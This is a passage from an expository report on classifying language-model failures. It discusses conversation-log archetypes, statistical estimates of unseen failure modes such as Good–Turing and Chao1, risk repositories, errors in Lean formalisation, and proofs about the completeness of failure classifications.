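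In the Calder Bay summary, the figure of 81 homes would be a confidence trap if the resident believed it. The missing deadline could be a silent mismatch if the resident had asked what to do, because a competent summary of the test results would not answer that question. The same conversation would then belong to two archetypes.

Potts and Sudhof intend this overlap. It is stranger that they count a death spiral as an invisible failure, because a user who keeps correcting the model is openly signalling a problem. Such a conversation would fit better among the visible or mixed failures.

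Annotators also found some archetypes hard to identify. When they worked from the signals, their overall kappa for the archetypes was 0.81, but it was 0.32 for drift, the most common archetype in the first version. When they had only the conversations, the overall kappa dropped to 0.52. Much of the agreement therefore depends on signals that models had produced.

The mystery failure is the residual category, and its share of failures fell sharply between the two versions. In the first, a program assigned it whenever a failed conversation had no other signal, and it was the third most common of the eight categories. In the second, it contained 10 of the 62,557 failures. That low count is weak evidence of near-complete coverage, because the instructions told the annotating model to use this category "sparingly" and to prefer a named archetype "if one fits even partially".

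### Who gives a sign

Some failures are invisible because the conversations are short. In the sample for the first version, 63.5 per cent of conversations contained only one user message, so a user who got a bad answer had no later message in which to object. Among conversations with several user messages, the invisible share fell to about 55 per cent in the first version and 50 per cent in the second. A person who left after one bad answer may have noticed the problem immediately and gone to a search engine.

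Users also differ in how readily they object. In a follow-up study of about 27,000 conversations up to July 2025, *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof had a model rate each user's skill with AI. They report these results after removing two large groups of near-identical conversations:

| | Most skilled users | Least skilled users |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 64% | 24% |
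| Failures that were entirely invisible | 22% | 86% |

The most skilled users had more failures partly because they attempted harder tasks. A company that relied on its users' reactions would overestimate the difference between the groups. In 100 conversations from each group, users would give some sign of about 50 failures in the skilled group and three or four in the other. The skilled group's failure rate would seem about 14 times as high, although by the model's count it was less than three times as high.

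The association between skill and visible failures is partly built into the ratings. The model rated users' skill lower for passively accepting answers and higher for repeated refinement, so users who pushed back were likely both to be rated as skilled and to make failures visible. The results show that some kinds of user rarely signal failures, but they are weaker evidence that teaching people to use AI would make them object more often.

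The visibility of failures also varies with the subject of the conversation. Of the ten most common subjects in the first version of the earlier study, only software development was strongly associated with visible failures. Programmers can run the code they receive and see at once if it crashes, while someone who asks for general knowledge has no equally quick test.

Conversation logs have their own selection biases. The two groups that Potts and Sudhof removed made up more than a fifth of their sample. One consisted of variations on an image-generation prompt that went viral in 2023. The other apparently came from a person who had connected the free service to an online game. A few popular or automated uses can therefore strongly affect which failures look common.

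### The same prompts with newer models

WildChat's conversations are with old models, so Potts and Sudhof needed to check whether the archetypes would still apply to newer ones. For the first version, they used Claude Opus 4.6 to examine 1,044 failures. It classified 91 per cent as involving how the model interacted with its user, often because the model answered when it should have asked a question, and 94 per cent as failures that would probably persist with a much more capable model. The 94 per cent figure is a model's prediction about other models, and Potts and Sudhof suggested testing it directly.

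They did so in the revised version by giving newer models 2,000 prompts from single-message conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7 per cent to under 10 per cent. A drop of at least three-quarters is hard to reconcile with the earlier prediction, although the samples differ and the prediction also covered longer conversations.

The mix of archetypes among the remaining failures seemed stable. If that holds more widely, better models fail less often but in familiar ways, and the list could stay useful for some time. The rerun cannot establish this for all eight archetypes, because a death spiral or an unacknowledged contradiction between answers takes more than one exchange. No user saw the new answers, so any claim that someone would have accepted a false one is an inference.

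The failure rate may also be lower in part because the judges missed more mistakes. Potts and Sudhof acknowledge that their annotating model worked well partly because it was much more capable than GPT-4, whose answers it checked in the first version. Newer models are closer to the judges in ability, so their mistakes may be harder to detect.

### What each kind of record misses

The three lists divide failures on different principles. The incident list goes by the stage at which a failure arises, the complaint list by the quality that users find missing, and the archetypes by the course of a conversation. One can still compare what each kind of record is likely to contain:

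| Failure | Incident reports | Complaints | Conversation logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster uses AI to impersonate someone | Malicious use | Unlikely, since the victim is not the user | A request that the system fulfilled |
| A lawyer files invented citations | Hallucination and improper use | Valid and reliable | The confidence trap, if the annotator detects the invention |
| An update changes a chatbot's personality | Unlikely | Safe | Nothing unusual in any one conversation |
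| A user accepts a plausible answer to the wrong question | Unlikely | Unlikely | The silent mismatch |

Invented citations have a good chance of appearing in all three kinds of record, but each of the other failures is likely to appear in only one. The WildChat study also excluded conversations that the collection labels as adversarial or explicit, which removed some of the behaviour that dominates the incident reports. A low count in one kind of record may therefore mean only that the failure seldom gets recorded there, and a larger sample of the same kind would not fix this. Statistical estimates of unseen failures have the same limitation if they use only one kind of record.

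Some failures go unnoticed by annotators, users and journalists alike. If the system had looked up the water notice itself and the log kept only its answer, an annotator could not know there was a deadline. The resident might blame the rejected application on bad luck, and no journalist would hear about it.

Researchers can recover some of the missing information by asking users what happened. *MonitrLLM* (2026) combines 194 conversations with the users' ratings and notes on the outcome. Most of the failures became clear only when the researchers read the conversation and the note together. One participant wrote that a piece of writing "still sounded very AI", although nothing in the conversation pointed to a recognisable failure. Users' answers also depend on when they are asked. A Calder Bay resident would probably have been satisfied with the summary in early June, but would have rated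 it very differently in July.

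## Testing coverage: unclassified failures and estimates of the unseen

People who build a classification from examples usually stop collecting them when new examples no longer produce new categories. The categories then fit the failures examined so far, but the next failure may not fit any of them. Researchers can test how well the categories cover new failures by classifying failures that weren't used to create them, or estimate the coverage from how often each category has appeared.

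### When builders stop

Qualitative researchers call the usual stopping point saturation. They code new cases until several in a row add nothing to the list, as MAST's developers did with agent runs. How much this proves depends on how many cases "several" is. If a share p of all failures belongs to kinds that are not on the list, the chance that m failures in a row reveal none of them is

(1 − p)^m

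If 5 per cent of failures are of unlisted kinds, a run of 20 failures will include none of them 36 per cent of the time. A team that stops once 20 failures in a row fit the list will therefore often stop too early.

Broad categories also saturate much sooner than narrow ones. Pitre and colleagues measured this on 3,211 failed runs of their debating agents, which they had labelled with 6 broad categories, 11 intermediate ones and 26 specific labels. They drew random samples of different sizes, ten times each, and counted how many of the 26 labels appeared:

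| Failed runs in the sample | Specific labels found, on average |
|---|---|
| 50 | 21.0 (80.8%) |
| 200 | 23.9 (91.9%) |
| 500 | 24.8 (95.4%) |
| 2,000 | 25.8 (99.2%) |
| 3,211 (all) | 26 (100%) |

Fifty runs were enough to find every broad and intermediate category. A team that checked saturation only at those levels could have stopped there and missed about five specific labels. The last labels to appear included sycophancy, poor sharing of information and treating two different answers as equivalent.

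The curve has to end at 26 because Pitre and colleagues sampled from labels they had already assigned. It shows how quickly sampling finds the kinds of failure already named, but it can't show how many remain unnamed.

In 2013, Nickerson and colleagues proposed a longer checklist for researchers in information systems. People building a classification go back and forth between examining cases and reasoning about categories until a set of ending conditions holds. They must have examined every case or a representative sample. The last round must not have added, merged or split any category, and every category must contain at least one case. They also judge whether the result is concise, robust, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory.

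The condition about the last round is a form of saturation and has the same weakness. It depends heavily on the sample being "representative", and nobody can check whether a sample represents failures that no one has recorded. The ban on empty categories can reduce future coverage, since it would remove subclasses such as those for tool use in the accounting study. Requiring a taxonomy to be extendible also implies that it may need new categories later.

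The checklist has not settled how to evaluate a finished classification. *An Update for Taxonomy Designers* (Kundisch, Muntermann and colleagues, 2021) reported that researchers applied the method inconsistently and without enough transparency, and needed more guidance on evaluation.

### Testing a list on errors named by others

The strongest direct test of coverage so far comes from software security. Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, studied how language models explain security flaws in C and C++ code. One such flaw, "use after free", occurs when a program uses memory it has already released. The models had to fill in a structured record listing the variables involved, what happens to each one along each path through the code, which flaws are present, and a verdict.

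Hu and colleagues define eight categories of reasoning error. One is "external assumption", in which a model treats something outside the code as fact. For example, an out-of-date comment led a model to assume that a function called "cache_remove" released memory.

Hu and colleagues tested the eight categories on 3,000 records produced by six models. Three other models, which had not seen the categories, listed the errors in each record in their own words. They used 324 different labels a total of 41,365 times. Hu and colleagues could assign 313 of the labels to one of the eight categories. The other 11 labels accounted for 21 uses, or 0.05 per cent. Eleven of those uses concerned formatting, such as misnumbered steps, and ten were one-off remarks about a particular function.

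This is good evidence because the categories came from the definitions of the flaws and the layout of the record, while the labels came from models that had not seen the categories. But the test is limited because the categories follow the parts of the record, and a model filling in a record will mostly make mistakes that belong to one of those parts. The eight categories might fit free-form explanations less well.

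The labelling models also missed many errors. In the same 3,000 records, GPT-4.1 flagged a contradiction between verdict and reasoning 152 times, while DeepSeek-V3 flagged one 2,205 times. Hu and colleagues later ran their own auditing system on a larger set and found this kind of error in 50 to 69 per cent of records, depending on the model that wrote them. If GPT-4.1 missed most instances of a listed kind of error, it could also have missed kinds of error that were not on the list.

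Some of the assignments also took judgement. Hu and colleagues put the label "omitted_guard", for a condition the model had left out, under incomplete traces. It could arguably go under fabricated paths, which include paths with the wrong conditions.

### When the test cases built the list

A smaller study shows what happens when the same failures serve to build a list and to test it. Kwon (2026), in *A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development*, had an AI model review five files from AI agent projects, most of them code that controls what an agent may do. The review produced 49 findings, and Kwon reports that all of them fit four classes of defect:

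- semantic boundary: code that is formally correct but does not do what its designers intended;
- silent failure: an error that looks like a normal result;
- missing contract guard: a stated requirement that the code does not enforce;
- dead correctness code: a safety check that can never run.

Kwon acknowledges deriving the classes from these same five files, so the perfect fit is little evidence of how well they would fit other files. The published class counts also add up to 41, which leaves eight findings without a stated class.

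The same study includes a small independent test, in which a quality engineer read the files before the AI review and noted eight problems. The AI review missed three of them, all in a written specification: the text broke off in the middle of a section, the code examples were formatted inconsistently, and placeholders made the examples impossible to run. None of the four classes clearly covers a document that breaks off. These three problems could not count against the classification because the AI review never found them.

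Even if the 49 findings had been a random sample from new files, the absence of misfits would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with as many as one defect in 17 falling outside the classification. If a share p of defects fits no class, the chance of seeing no misfit in 49 independent cases is (1 − p)^49, which stays above 5 per cent until p reaches about 6 per cent. Kwon would need about 300 independent cases without a misfit to bring that limit down to 1 per cent.

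### Estimating what nobody has seen

Statisticians have a method for estimating the share of unseen kinds. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that I. J. Good published it in 1953, reporting on work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre. Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed.

Suppose the Calder Bay utility collects 50 failures from its AI summaries and sorts them into 11 failure modes. The numbers are invented:

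| Failure mode | Times seen |
|---|---|
| Wrong number | 17 |
| Missing deadline or condition | 11 |
| Lost qualifier, such as "probably" | 8 |
| Unsupported addition | 5 |
| Details mixed in from another notice | 2 |
| Wrong street | 2 |
| Old telephone number | 1 |
| Broken link | 1 |
| Same paragraph twice | 1 |
| Wrong language | 1 |
| Refusal to summarise | 1 |

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next failure belongs to an unseen mode is

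f₁ / n

where f₁ is the number of modes seen exactly once and n is the number of failures. Here it is 5/50, or 10 per cent. To see why, take any one of the 50 failures out of the table and treat it as the next to arrive. It would look new only if it were the sole example of its mode, and five of the 50 are. Subtracting the result from 1 gives the estimated share of future failures that the list already covers, in this case 90 per cent. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses this formula to estimate how many different meanings a model's answers to a question can have.

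The number of modes still missing is a separate matter, because a 10 per cent chance could come from one fairly common mode or from a hundred rare ones. The Chao1 estimate uses f₂, the number of modes seen exactly twice:

unseen modes ≥ f₁² / (2f₂)

With the utility's numbers this gives 25/4, or about six. If all the rare modes are equally common, and each appears λ times on average in a sample of this size, the numbers of modes seen zero, one and two times are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. We can work out λ from f₁ and f₂, then use it to find the number seen zero times. If some rare modes are rarer than others, the true number of unseen modes tends to be higher.

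Chao1 therefore estimates a minimum, and *The Rest is Silence* (2025), which applies the method to music, points out that any coverage figure derived from it is a maximum. The utility has found 11 of at least 17 modes, or at most about 64 per cent. Its list can cover an estimated 90 per cent of failures and still lack a third or more of the modes, because the missing ones are rare. A rare mode can still be important, for example if one summary in ten thousand told residents that contaminated water was safe.

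A third formula, the Good–Toulmin estimate, predicts how many new modes further failures will reveal. If the new sample is t times as large as the old one, the prediction is

f₁t − f₂t² + f₃t³ − …

For 25 more failures (t = 0.5), the utility can expect about two new modes. *Rarity of Singletons Matters & Supplementary Materials* (2026) notes that the estimate works well until the new sample is as large as the old one, but can become unstable beyond that. For 100 more failures (t = 2), the term for the mode seen 17 times grows to 2¹⁷, and the formula predicts more than 130,000 new modes. The utility can use its data to forecast new modes over the next 50 failures or so, but not over the next year.

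### What counts as seen once

All three estimates depend on how finely the failures are divided. If the utility merged its five one-off modes into a single "miscellaneous" category, no mode would have been seen only once. Good–Turing and Chao1 would both drop to zero, although the utility would have learned nothing new about its failures. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which uses Good–Turing to estimate how often a deployed system will meet conditions that its data barely covers, also treats defining a "species" as a key step.

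Hu and colleagues accept a class of error as a category only if it recurs, which has the same effect as merging. This rule is sensible for a list that guides repairs, but it removes the one-off observations that the estimates need. If we count their ten one-off remarks as modes, the Good–Turing estimate is 10/41,365, or about one label in 4,000.

Even that figure is probably too low, because Good–Turing assumes independent observations and here three models labelled every record. If two of them described the same unusual error in the same way, it would count as seen twice, although it had occurred only once. Counting distinct errors instead of labels would give a fairer estimate.

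The order in which a judge checks the categories also matters. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) examined the mistakes of 12 models in 11 languages, using ordered tests that gave each failure a single label. More than one category applied to 50.1 per cent of the failures. Changing the order of the tests changed one category's share of failures by as much as 50 percentage points. Under such a procedure, a rare failure mode that usually occurs with a common one may never be assigned as a label, so it would look unseen however often it happened.

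### The price of the next failure mode

Arbuzov and colleagues ask how many more failures a team must examine to extend its list. Their claim applies only within a patch, meaning one fixed set of tasks, users and standards. They assume that the number of failure modes found after T failures is at most

A + σ ln T

until the patch has no more modes to find. A and σ are constants that differ from patch to patch. They call this a postulate, since they did not derive it from anything more basic.

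Under a logarithmic rule, multiplying the sample by a given factor always adds the same number of new modes. Arbuzov and colleagues use σ = 1.85 as a planning value. Finding five more modes then takes e^(5/1.85), or about 15, times as many failures, and finding ten more takes about 220 times as many. These are minimums, because the postulate only sets an upper limit on the rate of discovery. They become forecasts if discovery proceeds at that limit.

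The number of words in a growing collection of text follows a different rule, a power law. If failure modes did the same, the number found would be proportional to T^b, and with b = 0.5, going from 17 modes to 22 would take only (22/17)², or about 1.7, times as many failures. Arbuzov and colleagues think that b is lower for failures, at 0.24 to 0.32, which would raise the cost to between 2.2 and 2.9 times. The difference between the rules is large in practice:

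| Rule | Failures needed for 22 modes, if 10,000 revealed 17 |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic, σ = 1.85 | About 149,000 |
| Power law, b = 0.3 | About 24,000 |
| Power law, b = 0.5 | About 17,000 |

The planning value comes from a single data point, which is not enough to show whether growth is logarithmic. That point is ErrorAtlas, the machine-built list of 17 categories, and the calculation assumes that A is zero and that the list came from 10,000 failures. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used about 7,000. With that figure, finding five more modes would take 14 times as many failures instead of 15.

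The choice of σ makes more difference. Arbuzov and colleagues obtained values from 0.87 to 1.85 from three published lists and describe the highest as conservative. It is conservative for estimating how many modes a team should prepare for, but it also gives the most optimistic estimate of how many failures the team would need to find new ones. At 0.87, finding five more modes would take about 310 times as many failures.

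Measuring the curve would settle much of this, but Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured it. In May 2026 they wrote that nobody had published such a curve for any classification of language-model errors. Pitre and colleagues published a sampling curve that October. Their number of labels rose by 2.9 between 50 and 200 runs, but by only 1.0 between 500 and 2,000 runs, which is also a fourfold increase. A logarithmic rule would give equal gains, and a power law would give a larger gain the second time.

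Any curve flattens as it approaches the end of a closed list, so the flattening is weaker evidence against both rules than it looks. A better test would be to record free-text descriptions of failures in the order they arrive and count the different kinds as the sample grows. Someone could run a first version on the 324 labels from the security study, after merging those that mean the same thing.

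### Comparing a list with other lists

Builders can also look for gaps by comparing their list with other people's. The largest comparison covers risks from AI in general, not just failures of output. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a database based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), collects 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and sorts them into seven domains and 24 subdomains, such as "false or misleading information".

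The frameworks covered an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains. The narrowest covered one and the broadest 20. Only 7 per cent included risks from AI systems interacting, and 3 per cent included the welfare of AI systems.

Some frameworks are meant to cover only generative AI or chatbots, so one with eight subdomains is not necessarily bad. But anyone who used just one of the 74 as a checklist would probably miss much that other researchers had already described.

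The repository's own list seems close to saturation at this broad level. It had 23 subdomains in December 2024, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024). Its *Repository Update* (2025) records 18 more frameworks, including the study of 499 generative AI incidents described earlier, and several hundred more risks over the following year, but the number of subdomains rose by only one.

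This evidence is partly circular, because Slattery and colleagues adjusted their categories until the categories fit the risks they had collected. They coded 87 per cent of the 1,725 risks and left out the rest as too vague or not really risks. They have not yet tested whether outsiders can use the categories reliably. Comparing lists reveals only gaps that at least one list fills, so any risk missing from all 74 frameworks is also missing from the repository.

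### From published lists to reported events

Comparing a list with recorded events replaces that problem with the biases of whoever recorded them. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, made this comparison for responses to AI incidents, such as withdrawing a product or compensating a victim. They started with an MIT classification of ways to reduce AI risks, whose 23 subcategories came from 831 measures in 13 published frameworks. They then used a language model to extract the responses from news articles about 9,705 incidents in three databases.

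Many responses did not match the existing subcategories well, so Popchanovska and colleagues added nine, including court action, financial compensation and denial. The additions took a large share of the labels in every database:

| Database | Labels in added subcategories | All labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 1,556 | 4,218 | 36.9% |
| AIAAIC | 1,670 | 4,500 | 37.1% |
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | 6,403 | 15,276 | 41.9% |

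The figure of about 40 per cent overstates the share of responses that the original list missed, because some of the additions divide up what it already covered. For example, switching off a faulty feature now has its own subcategory, but the original list mentioned emergency shutdowns under "incident response and recovery". Other additions, such as a company's denial of responsibility, were outside the scope of the original list, which covers measures that reduce risk.

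Denial is the only addition that Popchanovska and colleagues could not relate to a subcategory in the original list. It received 288 of roughly 24,000 labels, just over 1 per cent. The share of responses that the original list did not cover is therefore between 1 and 42 per cent, depending on how loosely its categories are applied. News coverage also affects the result, because journalists hear about lawsuits more often than about models that engineers retrain without publicity.

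Popchanovska and colleagues checked the extended list on 50 other articles and found its categories sufficient. As with 49 defects, fitting all of 50 random cases would still be consistent with a miss rate of about 6 per cent. These cases were not random either, because the researchers found them with search terms such as "hallucinations" and "failures". Several of the incidents were also in the three databases.

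### When the failures change

Every estimate here depends on the assumption that the next failure is drawn from the same pool as the earlier ones. The 10 per cent figure for Calder Bay holds only while the utility uses the same AI system for the same job. If the utility let the system submit applications for residents, the system might apply twice for one household or agree to terms that the resident had not seen. The utility would find no sign of either failure in its table of faulty summaries, even after collecting a thousand more.

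Arbuzov and colleagues accept this limit. When the tasks, users or standards change, both constants in their formula and the total number of failure modes change too, and remedies built for the old conditions cover the new ones less well. They note that nobody has tested their framework on agents or long scientific work, where new modes may appear faster. Slattery and colleagues expect new categories of risk where existing ones meet, for example when developers combine language models with robots.

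How much a new model changes the pool of failures is uncertain. When Potts and Sudhof reran old prompts on newer models, the models failed far less often but in a similar mix of ways. Cemri and colleagues had to revise their list of failures three times while a program was redesigning the system the list described. These results are compatible, since Potts and Sudhof replaced the model and kept the prompts, while the program in the second study changed how the system worked.

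Researchers can make their tests more realistic by holding out failures from a later period or a different model. They could build the list from failures up to June and test it on those from July, or build it from some models' failures and test it on another's, as Wang and colleagues did with a fourth model's mathematical mistakes. A random tenth of the failures would probably fit the list well, because it comes from the same models and months as the rest. Testing on later failures or another model measures how well a list fits failures after changes that have already happened, but the next change may be larger.

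The Good–Turing estimate can at least help a team notice a change. If the estimate is 10 per cent and the pool stays the same, about five of the next 50 failures should belong to modes not on the list. If 15 do, the utility has good reason to think that its system, or the way residents use it, has changed since it was studied.

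## What can be proved: partitions, residual categories and impossibility

Samples of failures can only provide estimates of how much a classification will cover, but logic can guarantee that it covers every failure, even if nobody has examined any. It is much harder to find categories that cover everything and also help an engineer decide what to repair.

### Complete by construction

The simplest way to make a list of categories complete is to add "other". A sequence of yes-or-no questions also works, and it makes the categories mutually exclusive. Each answer leads either to a category or to another question. If every question has a definite answer and the sequence always ends, each failure falls into exactly one category. Safety engineers use the same logic in fault trees, which start from an event they want to prevent and branch into the conditions that could cause it.

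A classification can be complete even if the questions it is built on aren't sensible. Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, give the example of sorting harms by whether the day of the month is a prime number. The two categories cover every harm, but nobody learns anything from them. Critch and Russell conclude that a classification is useful only if it reveals new risks or suggests helpful interventions.

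### A partition of the water summary

A more informative partition comes from comparing the claims in the water notice with those in its summary. Let A be the set of claims in the notice and B the set of claims in the summary. Then

A ∪ B = (A ∩ B) ∪ (A \ B) ∪ (B \ A)

Every claim in either text belongs to exactly one of three groups: claims in both texts, claims only in the notice, and claims only in the summary.

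One more question divides each of the groups in which the texts differ. For a claim found only in the notice, we can ask whether the summary puts a new claim of its own on the same point. For a claim found only in the summary, we can ask whether the notice rules it out. This gives five categories, which hold all ten of the claims in the two texts:

| Category | Where the claim is | Claims in the example |
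|---|---|---|
| Kept | In both texts | 240 homes tested; in March; pipes replaced; free of charge |
| Replaced | Only in the notice; the summary has a new claim on the same point | 18 homes over the limit; old pipes "probably" the cause |
| Dropped | Only in the notice; the summary has nothing new on the point | Apply by 30 June |
| Contradicted | Only in the summary; the notice rules it out | 81 homes over the limit |
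| Unsupported | Only in the summary; the notice does not rule it out | Old pipes are the cause; about 50,000 people served |

Each claim falls into at most one category, but a single mistake can involve two. Changing 18 to 81 puts one claim under "replaced" and another under "contradicted". Every replaced claim has a counterpart like this in the summary, so an annotator can count the pair as one failure and label it according to the claim in the summary. That leaves three kinds of failure (dropped, contradicted and unsupported), which cover all four things wrong with the summary.

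The comparison finds the missing deadline, but someone still has to decide whether the reader needed it.

It also leaves out everything about a text except its claims. "Only 18 homes exceeded the limit" and "as many as 18 homes exceeded the limit" give the same number, but the first reassures readers and the second alarms them. A summary could put the deadline in its last line, which most residents would not reach. A system could return the whole notice word for word, and every claim would count as "kept", although the resident had asked for something short.

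Adding a final question, "is anything else wrong with the summary?", would make the list complete for failures of every kind. But misplaced emphasis, an unsuitable tone and excessive length would share one category, although an editor would correct each of them differently.

### Fallback categories in formalised mathematics

A more elaborate attempt at a partition comes from mathematics. Before a computer can check a proof, someone has to translate the theorem into a formal language such as Lean. Language models now do much of this translation. If they get it wrong, the computer may accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Many such errors produce no warning. In Lean, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 if the numbers are natural numbers, because natural numbers cannot be negative.

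In *FORMALRX*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) sort these translation errors into 28 categories. Fifteen cover errors in mathematical meaning, such as writing "for all" where the original has "there exists". Eleven concern the conditions under which a statement holds, and two concern how Lean calculates. They describe the categories as a partition, meaning that no two overlap and together they include every error.

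An order of priority makes the categories mutually exclusive. A category for a specific kind of error takes precedence over one for where the error occurs. In one case, a model changed "if and only if" to a one-way "if … then" in the conclusion of a theorem. The error was first labelled "conclusion error", and a second check changed the label to "logical connective misuse".

The classification of errors in formal statements relies on fallback categories based on position to be exhaustive. A formal statement has assumptions, a conclusion and sometimes helper definitions. An error that fits no specific category goes under whichever of these parts contains it. A label such as "missing premise" is more useful than a plain "other" because it at least shows where to look, and often what to add.

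However, the definitions overlap. The researchers call "conclusion error" the "ultimate catch-all" for any error outside the specific categories and the assumption categories. Read literally, this includes errors in helper definitions, which have their own category. In practice, the labels seem to depend on where the error occurs.

A language model inserted errors of each kind into correct statements to make training data. Of the 52,521 errors the team kept, 14 per cent were missing premises and 9 per cent were conclusion errors, the two largest categories. Together with redundant and incorrect premises, these fallback categories made up at least 32 per cent. The model produced the errors on request, so the shares are weak evidence about real translations, but they show that a classifier can use the fallback categories heavily even when about 23 specific ones are available.

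Wang and colleagues also concede that their list reflects the failures they observed "rather than a provably complete space", and that new errors may not fit it cleanly. This is consistent with their claim of a partition, because the fallback categories guarantee only that every error receives a label, not that the label describes the error well. A new kind of mistake in a conclusion, for example, would be counted as another conclusion error.

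The team tested whether detailed feedback is useful. A model translated 100 problems, with eight attempts at each, and then revised its failures over three rounds. Feedback from their system raised the number of problems with at least one correct translation from 42 to 49. Telling the model only that a translation was wrong raised it from 42 to 44. The detailed feedback contained the category, the location and a corrected statement, so the experiment does not show how much the category contributed.

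### Risks sorted by responsibility

Critch and Russell built their classification from five yes-or-no questions, where a "yes" leads to the next question and a "no" ends the sequence. It covers harms to society as a whole, so it is much broader than a list of output failures, but the logic is the same.

| Question | Type of risk if the answer is "no" |
|---|---|
| Is one unified group mainly accountable for creating the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
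| Did its creators expect it to have a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected |
| Did they intend it to harm anyone? | 4. Wilful indifference |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponisation |

If the answer to all five is "yes", the risk is of type 6, state weaponisation.

Type 1 makes the list exhaustive. Critch and Russell criticise a 2015 classification by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for assuming that each system has creators with a single intention. Types 2 to 6 make the same assumption, so type 1 covers the cases where it is false. Critch and Russell describe type 1 as a hedge against gaps in the other five.

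Unusually, this category turned out to be one of the most useful, because it drew attention to harms that arise when many systems interact and nobody in particular is to blame. The paper's real-world example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from different companies reacted to one another and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market within minutes. An analyst who looked for a culprit behind every harm could easily miss such a case.

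The guarantee still depends on each question having a definite answer. Suppose a company writes most of an open-source program and hundreds of volunteers write the rest. If the program causes harm, two analysts could disagree about whether a unified group is mainly accountable. Both could classify the harm, as the logic ensures, but they would put it under different types.

The questions also concern creators rather than users. Critch and Russell place the unexpected repurposing of a research prototype under type 2. By the same reasoning, a fraudster's use of a commercial voice generator would fall under type 2, 3 or 4, depending on what the company had expected. Someone who wanted to reduce fraud might prefer a classification that starts with the fraudster.

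### When engineers assume nothing

Engineers of distributed systems, in which several computers work together, have studied what it costs to cover every possible failure. They often run copies of a program on separate machines so that the service continues if one fails. How many copies they need depends on how the machines might fail. The usual classes are nested, each including the one before it:

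- Crash: the machine stops and sends nothing more.
- Omission: some of its messages never arrive.
- Timing: messages arrive too early or too late, where "never" counts as infinitely late.
- Arbitrary: the machine does anything at all, including sending wrong values.

The last class is complete because it assumes nothing about what a faulty machine will do. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, expresses this with the "coverage" of an assumption, meaning the probability that it holds in the real system. (This is a different quantity from the coverage of a classification.) If assumption X implies assumption Y, then

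P(Y) ≥ P(X)

because Y holds whenever X does. "Machines fail only by crashing" may be true nearly always. "Machines fail in some way or other" is always true, so its coverage is 1.

Tolerating arbitrary faults takes more machines than tolerating crashes. If faulty machines can only crash, engineers need k + 1 machines to tolerate k faults, since one survivor is enough and they can trust whatever it sends. If faulty machines can behave arbitrarily, one of them might send different values to different machines, and engineers need at least 3k + 1. For two faults, this means seven machines instead of three.

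Extra machines also create more opportunities for failure. In Powell's example, a machine fails once in five years on average and has to run for ten hours, so its chance of failing in that time is about 0.00023. Suppose machines fail independently and the system has to tolerate one fault. The two-machine system fails if both machines do, which happens about 5 times in 100 million if every fault is a crash. The four-machine system fails if any two of its machines do, and because there are six possible pairs, this happens about 31 times in 100 million.

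The simpler design is therefore about six times as reliable if its assumption holds. But a single fault of another kind can make it fail, and it loses its advantage if more than about 0.06 per cent of faults are not crashes. Powell concludes that more permissive assumptions do not necessarily make a system more dependable. The best choice depends on how often the narrower assumption fails, which engineers have to measure.

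The arbitrary class includes every kind of failure, but it doesn't limit how many machines fail. The design still assumes that at most k do, and a flaw in a program that they all run could break that assumption.

For the water summary, the equivalent of an arbitrary failure is a single category called "something is wrong with it". That category covers every failure, but the only general remedy is for someone to check the whole summary against the notice. A program that looks up each figure could be an easier remedy for a narrower category such as "wrong number", but that category leaves out other failures.

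This trade-off is common. Slattery and colleagues found that many classifications of AI risk aim to be comprehensive and let their categories overlap, while others stay short and leave gaps. The category that guarantees completeness usually reveals the least about causes and remedies. The exceptions, such as type 1 in Critch and Russell's list and the position-based categories for Lean, are based on questions chosen because the answers would be informative.

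### An endless supply of failures

A complete classification would be more useful if engineers could attach a remedy to every category. Arbuzov and colleagues argue that no finite set of remedies is enough in an open-ended domain. They fix a tolerance ε and count a failure mode as covered when a remedy reduces its error rate below ε. Failures belong to the same mode only if any remedy that covers one also covers the others.

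In their Proposition 1, they assume that the domain contains an infinite sequence of failures f₁, f₂, f₃, … and that no finite set of remedies that covers all the earlier failures also covers the next one. They conclude that the domain has infinitely many failure modes and that no finite set of remedies covers them all.

The second conclusion follows by contradiction. If some finite set covered every mode, it would cover the first hundred failures in the sequence. By the premise, it would then miss the hundred and first.

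The proof is short because the premise already contains most of the conclusion. Arbuzov and colleagues themselves call it a "definitional impossibility result". As worded, the premise is also stronger than it needs to be. It implies that no finite set of remedies covers both f₁ and f₂, not even a set with a separate remedy for each, so two failures would complete the argument. A more realistic premise is that there are infinitely many modes and each remedy covers only finitely many of them. Any finite set of remedies then covers finitely many modes, and infinitely many remain.

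Whether real domains satisfy either premise is an empirical question, and Arbuzov and colleagues do not claim to have proved that they do. It is plausible for AI systems in general, because people keep finding new tasks, tools and standards for them. But a single remedy could make it false by covering infinitely many modes, for example if a careful expert or a much more capable model could catch mistakes of unlimited variety.

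The result also concerns the worst case, not the average. Suppose that the most common mode causes half of all failures, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on without end. Remedies for the ten most common modes would deal with 99.9 per cent of failures, although infinitely many modes would have no remedy. Most engineers would accept that, unless one of the remaining modes was catastrophic.

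Proposition 1 allows an exhaustive classification, since one category can contain infinitely many modes. But if remedies still work when engineers combine them, any finite, exhaustive list for a domain to which the proposition applies must include at least one category that no finite set of remedies can fully cover. Otherwise, the remedies for each category could be combined into one finite set that covers the whole domain, which is impossible by the proposition. "Other" is the obvious candidate, but a broad named category such as "reasoning error" could have the same problem.

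### A bounded patch

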